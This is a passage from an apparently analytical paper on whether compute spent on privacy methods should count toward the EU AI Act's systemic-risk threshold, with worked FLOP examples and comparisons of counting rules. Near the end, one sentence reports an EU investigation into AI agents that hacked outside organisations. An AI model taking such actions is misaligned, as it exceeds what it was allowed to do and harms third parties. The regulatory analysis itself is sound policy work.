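Microsoft's submission made a version of the incentive argument. The draft guidelines added the compute for later modifications to the original model's total, even when another company made the modifications. Microsoft warned that this could create "perverse incentives, such as avoiding minor safety modifications", for companies whose models were just below the threshold. A small company could also become the provider of a systemic-risk model by making a minor change.

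The one-third criterion in the final guidelines largely solved this problem for outside companies. The original provider's own modifications still count, but minor ones take so little compute that they will rarely push a model over the threshold, as the 0.2% row shows. Microsoft gives no example of a developer who held back a safety change for this reason. It also had a wider interest in looser rules, since it asked the Commission in the same submission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and to stop counting compute for synthetic data.

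Even a developer close to the threshold has options other than giving up privacy, so step 3 does not necessarily follow. Suppose the developer of the reference run wants to use ghost clipping and expects all ten operations per parameter and token to count. It could keep the total below 10^25 FLOP by training on slightly fewer than 10 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. It could also switch to book-keeping, which gives the same privacy with far fewer operations. Full counting would then encourage a more efficient method without weakening protection, though encryption has no such easy substitute.

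### What data protection law encourages

Although the incentive may be small, it works against the aims of EU data protection law. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, which means that organisations must build suitable safeguards into their processing, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, stated that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it is insignificant. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should consider when they assess this.

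Using privacy methods can benefit a developer legally, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Dropping them can also carry a legal risk, since violating Article 25 can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These incentives may outweigh a small risk of crossing the compute threshold, at least for developers who train on a lot of personal data.

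The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a newer draft that the Board put out for consultation in July, go further. They advise developers who collect training data from the internet to consider synthetic data in place of personal data, to anonymise or pseudonymise what they collect, and to limit memorisation by the model. Such developers often rely on their "legitimate interest" as a legal basis, which requires them to weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, and these measures can help them pass that balancing test.

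Some of this advice adds to a model's compute total. Suppose the developer of the reference run replaces six trillion of its 15 trillion tokens with private synthetic text, which it generates with another 100-billion-parameter model. Generation takes two operations per parameter and token:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that they keep private. Counting it would raise a developer's total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25. The developer would then take on the systemic-risk obligations because it followed the data protection authorities' advice.

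But the developer could have chosen a safeguard that uses less compute. The Board also suggests simple filters that remove data with a recognisable format, which use hardly any. Another draft from July, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), is meant to help organisations anonymise data safely "where possible and proportionate". The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the Board does not specify when to use differential privacy or synthetic data. Developers therefore have some freedom to choose methods that use few operations, though these may protect people less.

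The AI Act also favours privacy methods. Recital 69 mentions encryption, as well as technology that brings algorithms to the data so that the raw data need not be copied or transmitted, as in federated learning. Article 4a requires privacy-preserving measures when providers use sensitive data to correct bias. The Act thus encourages some methods whose operations it may count towards its compute threshold. A developer can comply with both sets of rules, but doing so may cost more than the legislators expected.

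The AI Act and the GDPR have different purposes, which may help explain why nobody reconciled them on this point. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the Act as a product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights, and notes some "tension and inconsistency" between them.

Joint guidance could address this. The EDPB and the Commission's AI Office are preparing guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law interact, according to *DMA and GDPR*, a notice from the Croatian data protection authority (AZOP). In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that the guidelines would include practical examples of compliance. In June, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in *A view from Brussels* that it expected a draft soon and that the final version could follow by the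 end of the year. No draft appears to have been published by early December, and nothing indicates that the guidelines will cover compute counting.

### An exemption for reducing risk

Casper and colleagues generally want developers to count all the compute in a project, but they propose an exemption based on the incentive argument. Developers could leave out work they do only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. The paper gives three examples, none of which is a privacy method: filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks.

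The proposal would exempt refusal training even though this training updates the model's parameters, so adding noise to every update would not disqualify privacy-preserving training from an exemption. But Casper and colleagues oppose excluding recomputed activations, so a provider could not cite that exclusion as a precedent. The provider would have to show that its privacy work reduces a risk to society.

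They do not define "societal risks". Their example of abuse material suggests that the term can include harm to identifiable people, since filtering protects the victims shown in it. A model that reveals memorised medical records could likewise harm many patients. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights. Differential privacy and the unlearning of personal data therefore seem to address societal risks.

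The case for leaving out compute used for encryption and multi-party computation is less clear, because these methods can also protect business secrets. Two banks that train a fraud detection model on secret-shared data may want to protect their customers, but they may also want to hide their customer lists from each other. The operations are the same in either case, so a regulator would have to ask whose interests they serve.

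The word "only" is another difficulty, because a strict reading would disqualify encryption that a developer uses partly to obtain useful data. Hospitals, for example, might refuse to share their records without it. But refusal training also has commercial benefits, since customers prefer a chatbot that does not embarrass them, and Casper and colleagues would still exempt it. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the operations themselves increase capability than to require that the developer have no other motive.

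If the exemption covers only compute that does not make the model more capable, clipping, noise, masking and the suppression stage of unlearning could qualify, but exempting them would hardly change the total because they take so little compute. The extra tokens that make up for noise, the local training in a federation and the distillation that follows suppression would not qualify, because they make the model more capable. The exemption would make a large difference mainly for encrypted training, and perhaps for the redundant passes in ghost clipping.

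A developer would also have to give a rigorous justification that auditors could check. For encryption, the developer could use the algorithm's design to list the operations encryption adds, and compare small models trained with and without it, as Mihara did for handwritten digits. Casper and colleagues require this evidence because companies may present work that improves capabilities as safety work. Companies could also present such work as privacy protection.

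## What is the case for counting all of it?

There are three main arguments for counting privacy compute in full. Privacy methods sometimes make a model more capable, an exemption would reward developers who relabel ordinary training as privacy work, and rules for particular techniques soon go out of date. The second argument is the most serious, because a regulator often could not check how much of a run served only privacy. It is strongest against deductions for efficiency loss. The case for counting the arithmetic that encryption adds is weaker, because a provider can measure that arithmetic.

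### Privacy methods can raise capability

1. A developer should deduct only operations that do not make the model more capable.
2. Some privacy methods do make models more capable, either directly or by giving the developer access to better data.
3. Nobody can say in advance how much of a method's compute has this effect.
4. The law should therefore count all of it.

The direct effect would come from regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from memorising accidental details of its training examples. Clipping and noise might act as regularisation because they limit what a model can learn from any one example.

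There is some evidence that they do. In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 82 million parameters on 300 short, invented medical records. The model's perplexity on general text, where lower means better predictions, was 180 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 120 with differential privacy. However, the ordinary version had overfitted to the tiny dataset and lost some of its earlier ability. The noise added by differential privacy probably helped the model keep what it already knew rather than gain a new ability.

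Theoretical results for very small networks are mixed. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) finds that noise acts as regularisation in some cases, and that private training can work well if the useful signal in the data is strong enough and training stops early. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also allows that noise sometimes helps, but in its analysis the error from noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so 100 times as many updates would multiply that error by about ten.

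The evidence for clipping is somewhat better. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) proposes clipping each example's gradient in ordinary training, because a few extreme gradients can disrupt the training. *ZClip* (2025) reports faster training and slightly better test results for models with one billion parameters. But its method clips the combined gradient of each batch when it is abnormally large, so it does not provide the per-example limit that differential privacy needs.

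Privacy also calls for tighter clipping than a developer would otherwise choose, because the noise is proportional to the clipping limit. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes tests without noise on a model for the SwiftKey phone keyboard. Lowering the limit below 0.001 harmed the model, while raising it above 0.1 barely helped. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, clipping alone, and clipping with noise, and reports that clipping alone generally preserved performance on the models' tasks.

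For large-scale training, most of the evidence is against a benefit. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes it as well established that private training often reduces accuracy substantially, with noise as a main cause. McKenna and colleagues found that prediction error rose with noise, apart from random variation, and built this pattern into their scaling laws. Their models trained on less than one full pass of the data, which left little overfitting for regularisation to prevent. The same is largely true of large language models that rarely repeat text in training. Any benefit from clipping would come from less than 0.1% of the compute.

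The indirect effect, access to data, is more plausible. A hospital that will not send its records to an AI developer might still allow training on its own computers or on encrypted copies. McKenna and colleagues make a similar argument for differential privacy, because people's interactions with a model reflect real use better than web pages do, but a model trained directly on them may memorise and repeat them. For federated and encrypted training, the benefit is an inference, and no one appears to have measured how much capability such data adds.

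On this view, encryption is a way of using compute to get better data. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate artificial medical records, while another uses the same amount on encryption so that it can train on real ones. The EU counts the first company's compute if it doesn't make the records public, so it may seem unfair to exempt the second company's.

The comparison is imperfect because the amount of encryption is a poor guide to a model's capability. Encrypting worthless records takes as many operations as encrypting valuable ones, and a developer whom the hospital trusts with the plain records can get the same model without encryption.

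### An exemption would reward relabelling

1. If privacy operations do not count, a developer near the threshold gains by describing ordinary training as privacy work.
2. The same operations can serve either purpose, so a regulator would struggle to disprove the description.
3. Some highly capable models would therefore escape the systemic-risk obligations.

If developers could deduct the compute used to offset privacy noise, they could easily abuse the deduction. Suppose a developer uses differential privacy to train the 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It adds so little noise that ε is 1,000, a value that offers no meaningful protection and may barely affect learning. It then claims that five trillion of the tokens only made up for the noise, deducts them, and reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has gained from all 20 trillion tokens, but its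 reported compute is below the EU threshold. A maximum value for ε would rule out noise this weak, but the deduction would still depend on the developer's own estimate.

Developers already have other ways to stay below a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: extensive fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, adding new parameters to a trained model, and using more compute when a model answers. The paper does not discuss privacy methods, but its account of model reuse is relevant to unlearning. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and distil its abilities into a smaller one for sale. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by up to about tenfold.

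The European Commission's exclusion for parent models leaves this route partly open, although the teacher's forward passes during distillation probably count. An exemption for unlearning would open it further, because the developer could remove a minor piece of knowledge from the teacher, call the distillation "unlearning", and leave the student's training out of the count as well.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a way to separate legitimate fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining" without judging anyone's purpose. The prediction error of similar models varies by about 1%, so they treat an improvement of 2% as the smallest that is clearly not chance. Under the scaling law they use, this takes 14.4% more compute:

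0.98^(−1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

They therefore proposed that the American order, which President Trump has since revoked, should count fine-tuning only above 15% of the original training compute. This rule would leave out nearly all private fine-tuning and brief suppression, but would count thorough unlearning by distillation. However, 15% of the reference run is 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, and the run is only 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold, so a developer could cross that threshold with fine-tuning that does not count.

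Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute in a project, even operations that a model does not need in theory, such as multiplications by zero, because the chips perform them anyway. They argue that narrow accounting encourages "creative compliance". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model, which had served as a teacher.

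Erben and colleagues take a similar view of networks that store each weight in a single bit and so replace most multiplications with simpler steps. They recommend counting the operations the chips perform, not the full-precision operations these replace. Applying this to encryption would mean counting the machine operations instead of the plaintext-equivalent compute.

The best reply to the abuse argument is that the risk of abuse depends on how wide the exemption is. If a provider could deduct only the operations that encryption adds to each forward and backward pass, it would gain nothing by relabelling ordinary training, because the passes themselves would still count. Casper and colleagues propose a similarly limited exemption for work that only reduces risk.

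There is also an argument from fairness. Pistillo and Villalobos want the law to treat equally capable models alike, whatever technique the developer used. They would therefore lower the threshold about tenfold when a developer reuses a model, because compute then understates capability. By the same logic, the law should make an allowance when compute overstates capability, though they do not draw that conclusion. A regulator could answer that missing a dangerous model is the worse error, because it may put the public at risk, whereas the provider of a harmless model can contest its classification.

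### Rules for particular techniques go out of date

1. Training methods change faster than regulators revise their rules.
2. An exclusion for a particular technique must describe it precisely, so it becomes inaccurate when the technique changes.
3. Each revision takes work and makes it harder for developers to plan.
4. Regulators should therefore count everything unless there is a strong reason not to.

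Erben and colleagues make this argument for compute rules in general. They recommend counting compute by default because regulators can't predict future training methods and companies' figures should be comparable. For example, DeepSeek had recently spent about 20% of R1's training compute on the stages after pre-training, a shift that Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have foreseen a year earlier.

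Private training has changed just as quickly. In 2021, ghost clipping took ten operations per parameter per token, four more than ordinary training. A year later, book-keeping reduced the total to about six. If a regulator had responded to ghost clipping by letting every provider that used differential privacy deduct four operations, a provider that switched to book-keeping could have deducted four operations it no longer performed and reported only 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the reference run.

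Erben and colleagues warn, for a similar reason, against exempting training meant to improve safety. Its effects on safety and capability are hard to separate, so such exemptions would make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent. They do not mention privacy, so applying their warning to privacy-preserving training is an inference.

This argument fits some methods better than others. When a developer trains on extra tokens to make up for noise, or distils a model after suppressing some of its knowledge, the operations that serve privacy or safety also train the model. Bootstrapping an encrypted number does not train the model, so the reason for the warning does not apply.

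Erben and colleagues also raise a practical objection that applies whatever the purpose. A provider that relies on hardware measurements would need dedicated chips for the excluded work, and moving data between the chips could slow training.

However, a default of inclusion still needs rules for particular techniques. The same study gives separate advice on merged models, distillation and networks that use only some of their parameters, and the Commission already lists six exclusions. The study also warns that thresholds may discourage promising techniques that currently need a lot of compute, and recommends specific guidance for them. Its example is model merging, but encrypted training also fits that description. A regulator could also define an exclusion by what the operations do rather than by technique. Such a rule would probably last longer, but someone would still have to check the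 provider's figures.

### What could a regulator check?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) states that the EU and the United States have relied on developers' own compute figures without an independent technical way to verify them. Deducting the privacy overhead would require providers to report it as a second figure, and that figure is harder to check than the total.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead of logs for every chip, because training on 100,000 chips involves a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. Neither these averages nor cloud companies' records show which operations were done to protect privacy.

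Software can help identify the type of work. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers are also less accurate when training is spread across several cloud companies, as it can be in a federation, and they might fail to recognise encrypted training because it consists largely of integer arithmetic.

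Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for floating-point operations and other instructions, which could help distinguish encrypted from ordinary training. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against tampering. Secure counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

Erben and colleagues expect hardware-based and architecture-based estimates to agree within a factor of about two, and would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance. This check works poorly for privacy methods. Ghost clipping raises the operation count by a factor of 1.67, which is within the normal range, so the check would not expose a false claim to have used it. In the earlier example of encrypted training, the estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so an honest provider would look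 suspicious.

**Benchmark results.** A regulator could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. If a provider deducted operations that had improved the model, its test scores should be higher than expected for the compute it declared. But this check would miss small deductions. If 14.4% more compute is the smallest increase with a clear effect, nobody could detect a false deduction of 11%, which is enough to bring the reference run down to the threshold. With the flatter scaling curve from the DiLoCo experiments, the smallest detectable increase would be almost 50%.

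Differential privacy weakens this check further because the noise it adds lowers a model's scores. VaultGemma performs about as well as much older models, so its developers could have declared much less compute than they used, and its scores would still have been consistent with the declaration.

### When the provider cannot see the data

Privacy-preserving training does not always make compute harder to verify. Under differential privacy, the provider still sees everything, and the privacy guarantee offers an additional check. The guarantee depends partly on the batch size and the number of updates, which *VaultGemma* reports along with the noise multiplier (σ = 0.614). A regulator could use the same two figures to calculate the training compute, so a provider that understated the number of updates would also have to misstate its privacy calculation.

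Compute is harder to check in federated learning, because the coordinator relies on its clients' token counts and secure aggregation hides the updates that might reveal a false count. The coordinator can still calculate the compute used for the masks from the number of clients and parameters.

With homomorphic encryption, the server's operator cannot read the data but can see which operations the server performs. The number of operations depends on the program and the size of the inputs, not on the hidden values. A regulator could therefore check the claimed overhead without seeing anyone's records by running one batch of dummy data through the same program, counting the operations and multiplying by the number of batches. A similar check should be possible for multi-party computation if all the servers cooperate.

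Without such a test, a provider could hide a large amount of training compute by overstating the overhead of encryption. In the earlier example, encrypted training of a one-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^25 machine operations. Suppose the provider says that encryption multiplies the work by 10,000, but the true factor is 2,000. The encrypted run then needs only 2.4 × 10^24 operations, and the remaining 9.6 × 10^24 could go into further training of the reference-run model. That model's true total would be 1.86 × 10^25 FLOP, but the provider would have reported 9 × 10^24.

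### Which methods do the arguments reach?

| Method | Mixed effects | Abuse | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Reaches the extra tokens; barely affects clipping and noise | Strong for efficiency loss; weaker for redundant passes, which an auditor can find in the code | Strong, because clipping methods keep changing |
| Federated learning | Reaches local training, but not masking | Strong for local training; leaves masking untouched | Reaches exclusions for particular aggregation methods |
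| Homomorphic encryption | Only through access to data | Reaches false overhead claims, which a test batch could expose | Reaches fixed allowances, because overheads keep falling |
| Secure multi-party computation | Only through access to data | As for homomorphic encryption, if all servers cooperate | Reaches fixed allowances |
| Machine unlearning | Reaches distillation and retraining, but not suppression | Strong for distillation | Strong, because methods vary widely |

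## Which counting rule handles these methods best?

No single rule gives a sensible result for all five methods. Exempting whole methods is the worst option, because a developer could then train a frontier model by federated learning and report no compute. Plaintext-equivalent counting and itemised deductions both work well for encryption, but neither adjusts for the efficiency loss from noise or infrequent averaging. Counting everything and correcting errors afterwards can account for that loss, but it puts the burden of proof on the provider. Whether to deduct in advance or correct later depends partly on which mistake one considers worse.

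### The worked examples under each rule

The five rules are:

- Full count: the provider counts every operation the machines perform, on whole numbers as well as floating-point numbers, and the result is final.
- Blanket exemption: the law names certain privacy methods, and a training stage that uses one of them does not count.
- Plaintext-equivalent count: the provider counts the operations that the same training, with the same model and the same tokens, would have needed on unprotected data.
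- Itemised deduction: the provider starts from the full count and subtracts operations that serve only privacy, justifying each item in a report that an auditor can check.
- Count and correct: the provider makes a full count, but can then try to show that the model is not capable enough to need closer oversight.

The table applies the counting rules to examples from the earlier sections. The two encryption examples use a model with one billion parameters, and the others start from the reference run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. "Above" and "below" refer to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The "count and correct" rule starts with the same totals as the full count.

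| Example | Full count | Blanket exemption | Plaintext-equivalent count | Itemised deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with ghost clipping | Above (1.5 × 10^25) | Below (0) | Below (9 × 10^24) | Below (9 × 10^24) |
| Differential privacy with 20% more tokens to offset noise | Above (1.08 × 10^25) | Below (0) | Above (1.08 × 10^25) | Above (1.08 × 10^25) |
| Federated learning, masks for 1,000 clients | Below (9.02 × 10^24) | Below (0) | Below (9 × 10^24) | Below (9 × 10^24) |
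| Federated learning, 24% more training to offset infrequent averaging | Above (1.12 × 10^25) | Below (0) | Above (1.12 × 10^25) | Above (1.12 × 10^25) |
| Federated learning, 31% of updates unused | Above (1.3 × 10^25) | Below (0) | Below (9 × 10^24) | Depends on why the server left them out |
| Homomorphic encryption, 10,000-fold overhead | Above (1.2 × 10^25) | Below (0) | Below (1.2 × 10^21) | Below (1.2 × 10^21) |
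| Multi-party computation, 90-fold overhead | Below (1.1 × 10^23) | Below (0) | Below (1.2 × 10^21) | Below (1.2 × 10^21) |
| Unlearning by brief suppression | Below (9.02 × 10^24) | Below (9 × 10^24) | Below (9.02 × 10^24) | Below (9 × 10^24) |
| Unlearning by suppression and distillation | Above (1.62 × 10^25) | Below (9 × 10^24) | Above (1.62 × 10^25) | Above (1.62 × 10^25) |

Itemised deduction clearly changes the outcome of a full count in only two rows, ghost clipping and homomorphic encryption. In most other rows, the overhead is too small to matter or consists of ordinary training.

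### Counting everything or exempting whole methods

A full count treats all developers alike and requires no judgement about purpose. It mainly errs by putting a small encrypted model in the same class as models thousands of times its size. The result can also depend on the software, since the same private training exceeds the threshold with ghost clipping but can stay below it with book-keeping. California and New York come closest to this rule. To adopt it, EU legislators would first have to change the definition in Article 3, which covers only floating-point operations.

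A blanket exemption is just as simple, but it leaves out the operations that make a model capable. Federated learning is the obvious loophole, and unlearning would be another. A provider could finish a model, delete one person's records and retrain from scratch. Neither run would count toward the threshold, the first because the provider discarded it and the second because it was unlearning.

### Plaintext-equivalent compute

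For encrypted training, the plaintext-equivalent count is 6 × parameters × tokens, the usual architecture-based estimate. A provider can calculate it before training, and the result does not depend on the encryption software or the chips. The regulator still has to check that the rest of the chips' computation was due to encryption.

The rule conflicts with what Erben and colleagues recommend for networks with one-bit weights, where they would count actual operations rather than their full-precision equivalents. They estimate from energy figures that such networks could reduce the factor of six in the usual formula to as little as 0.16. With that factor, the reference run would total only 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the law counted equivalents for encryption and actual operations for one-bit networks, developers would get the lower figure in both cases.

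A different way of averaging estimates could have nearly the same effect as plaintext-equivalent counting. The main text of the study proposes the geometric mean of the hardware-based and architecture-based figures, but its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of two very different numbers. For the encrypted model it gives:

2 / (1 / (1.2 × 10^25) + 1 / (1.2 × 10^21)) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

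The geometric mean is 50 times higher, at 1.2 × 10^23.

Plaintext-equivalent counting does not help with efficiency loss, because training on the same tokens without noise would take just as many operations. It also does not help with unlearning by distillation, which is ordinary training on unprotected data.

### Effective compute

To account for efficiency loss, a regulator would have to estimate how much ordinary training would have produced an equally good model. Heim and Koessler discuss a measure of this kind called effective compute, which describes how much more training compute a developer would have needed to match a given performance if algorithms had not improved. For example, a model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4, measured by prediction error on test data.

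Heim and Koessler have improvements in algorithms in mind, which make effective compute larger than actual compute. Noise and infrequent averaging work the other way. In the example with eight federated participants, the developer needed 1.24 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error, so the effective compute is:

(1.12 × 10^25) / 1.24 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model would fall below the threshold, which no other way of adjusting the count achieves without exempting the whole run.

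However, the calculation is very sensitive to small errors. On the scaling curve used to get the factor of 1.24, mismeasuring the model's prediction error by 1% changes effective compute by about 22%. The result also depends on the measure of performance, as VaultGemma's mixed scores against GPT-2 show. Heim and Koessler note that prediction error is easier to measure and changes more smoothly with compute, while tests of ability are closer to real-world effects but easier to manipulate. A developer who wanted a low figure could deliberately make a model perform badly.

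They also point out that nobody can measure effective compute before training, and that outsiders would need confidential information to check it. They recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now, though companies can use it internally, for instance to decide when their own safety policies require new tests.

A further difficulty is that a consistent rule would have to count efficiency gains as well as losses. An estimate cited earlier puts the gains for language models at the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months. Over the 30 months between the adoption of the AI Act and December 2026, that amounts to a factor of about ten:

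2^(30/9) ≈ 10

An ordinary reference run in late 2026 would have an effective compute of roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP when measured against 2024 algorithms, which is far above the threshold. Adjusting for averaging would lower a federated learning developer's total by about 19%, but adjusting for better algorithms would raise it far more. Regulators could adjust only for privacy losses, but the result would no longer measure how capable a model is compared with others.

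### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues want developers to submit itemised compute reports that outsiders can audit, much as companies file financial accounts. A developer would explain its estimates and justify each exemption. The reports would help authorities find errors, and the prospect of an audit would encourage developers to be careful. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers also keep records of the chips used in each training phase, measured utilisation, training time, architecture and the assumptions behind their estimates.

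For privacy methods, a workable test is whether the developer could have left out an operation and ended up with the same parameters, apart from rounding and approximation errors. Applied to ghost clipping in the reference run, it gives this account:

| Step | Compute | Deduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| First backward pass: error sensitivities | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| First backward pass: ordinary gradient, never used | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
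| Second backward pass: error sensitivities again | 3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Second backward pass: sum of clipped gradients | 3 × 10^24 | No |

The provider would deduct 6 × 10^24 and report 9 × 10^24 FLOP. An auditor could test the claim by running the same batch with ghost clipping and with book-keeping, using the same noise. If the updated parameters match, the deducted steps contributed nothing to the model. Clipping and noise cannot be deducted because they change the parameters, but they make up less than 0.1% of the run.

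Subtraction is much less practical for encryption. In the encrypted-model example, the provider would subtract almost all of the 1.2 × 10^25 operations to arrive at 1.2 × 10^21. The permitted error of 30% would be 3.6 × 10^20 operations, so the provider would have to know the overhead to within 0.003% of the machine total. It makes more sense to calculate the plaintext-equivalent figure directly and explain the difference in the itemised report.

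Itemised deduction has the same gap as plaintext-equivalent counting, since it leaves efficiency loss in the total. It also needs qualified auditors. The European Commission acknowledges that the market for outside model evaluators is still developing, and auditing privacy overhead would require different skills.

### How much the tolerances settle

The Commission's 30% error margin is a share of the reported figure, while the 20% limit that Erben and colleagues proposed for detailed tracking is a share of all training compute. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin covers up to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP more, while the limit covers additions of less than 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

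| Addition to the reference run | Share of reported 9 × 10^24 | Share of new total | Within 30% margin? | Under 20% of total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Masks for 1,000 clients, or brief suppression | 0.2% | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Book-keeping, sequences of 1,024 tokens | 7% | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| Invented encryption overhead of 2 × 10^24 | 22% | 18% | Yes | Yes |
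| Book-keeping, sequences of 4,096 tokens | 27% | 21% | Yes | No |
| Opacus | 33% | 25% | No | No |
| Unused federated updates | 45% | 31% | No | No |
| Ghost clipping | 67% | 40% | No | No |
| Suppression and distillation | 80% | 44% | No | No |

The 10,000-fold encryption overhead is far outside both limits. The extra training that makes up for noise (17% of the new total) or infrequent averaging (19%) is small enough to fit within them. But the provider knows how many tokens it used, so it cannot treat the extra training as an estimation error. The extra training is also part of the main training run, which the provider has to track anyway.

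Erben and colleagues defend the 20% limit partly by arguing that compute thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so even counting a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP as 4 × 10^25 would make little difference. This is true of models well above the threshold. But the reference run needs only 11% more compute to cross it, so the tolerance could determine how a model like this is classified.

Under their proposal, the authority could still ask a provider to count a small item, because a short training stage can add important abilities. Their example is Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model. Training it on preferences between answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Masks and redundant passes add no abilities, so the authority would have less reason to ask providers to count them.

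The tolerances therefore settle the question for small overheads a provider has not measured, but not for ghost clipping, thorough unlearning or fully encrypted training.

### Counting first and correcting afterwards

EU law already provides a way to correct the count. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks and may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for the compute figure to two significant digits and a description of how the provider estimated it.

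The provider must submit its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training begins. The Commission therefore accepts forecasts of test results, for example from scaling experiments, as well as actual scores. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's size, data, architecture and training techniques. A developer using differential privacy could train several small private models, forecast the large model's scores and explain how noise limits them. The developer can then account for the efficiency loss without converting it into a number of operations.

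The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, not with a fixed level, so the case for a weak private model should become easier to make as the frontier advances. But the Commission also considers how far the compute total exceeds the threshold. If the total included a huge encryption overhead, that overhead would weaken the provider's case, even though it is the error the provider wants to correct.

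The systemic-risk obligations apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for its decision. Before the Commission rejects the arguments, the provider can see a draft, respond to it and consult its file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

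The Commission can also correct in the other direction, by designating a model that falls below the threshold under Article 51(1)(b). The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include model size, data, abilities and number of users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

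The Commission has been able to take these decisions since August 2025. By December 2026, no contested classification or designation appears to have become public, and the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the first investigation concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first information requests show it expects providers to have checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. It is therefore still unknown how much evidence the Commission would want from the provider of a private model, or how long a decision would take.

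### Which mistake costs more

If the Commission wrongly includes a model, the provider pays for evaluations, reporting and security that the model does not need, and the regulator spends time supervising it. The evaluation unit had 36 staff, Stan reported in July (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and every harmless model on the list leaves the regulator less time for those.

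A wrongly excluded model may reach the public without the required evaluation, incident reporting or security. The Commission could designate it, but only after finding out about it. Providers have a strong incentive to report a wrong inclusion but benefit from staying silent about a wrong exclusion. This favours counting the compute first and correcting wrong inclusions later. Heim and Koessler likewise accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, if developers can later drop any that prove unnecessary.

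A simple calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that a model near the threshold is dangerous enough to need the extra duties, C the cost of applying them to a harmless model, and H the expected harm from leaving a dangerous one out. Inclusion is the better choice if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

With invented figures of €5 million for C and €1 billion for H, inclusion is worthwhile if p is above about 0.5%. If H is €50 million, p must be above 9%. People who disagree about how much harm advanced models could do, or how far the law should guard against unlikely disasters, will therefore prefer different rules even if they agree on every compute figure.

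The probability p also differs between methods. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on encrypted data, p is very low however many operations the machines performed, so deducting the encryption overhead carries little risk if an auditor has confirmed it. For a 100-billion-parameter model whose provider attributes a quarter of its tokens to noise, p depends on whether that claim is true, and the regulator may not be able to tell. The Commission could allow a deduction for encryption and leave providers to raise efficiency loss under Article 52.
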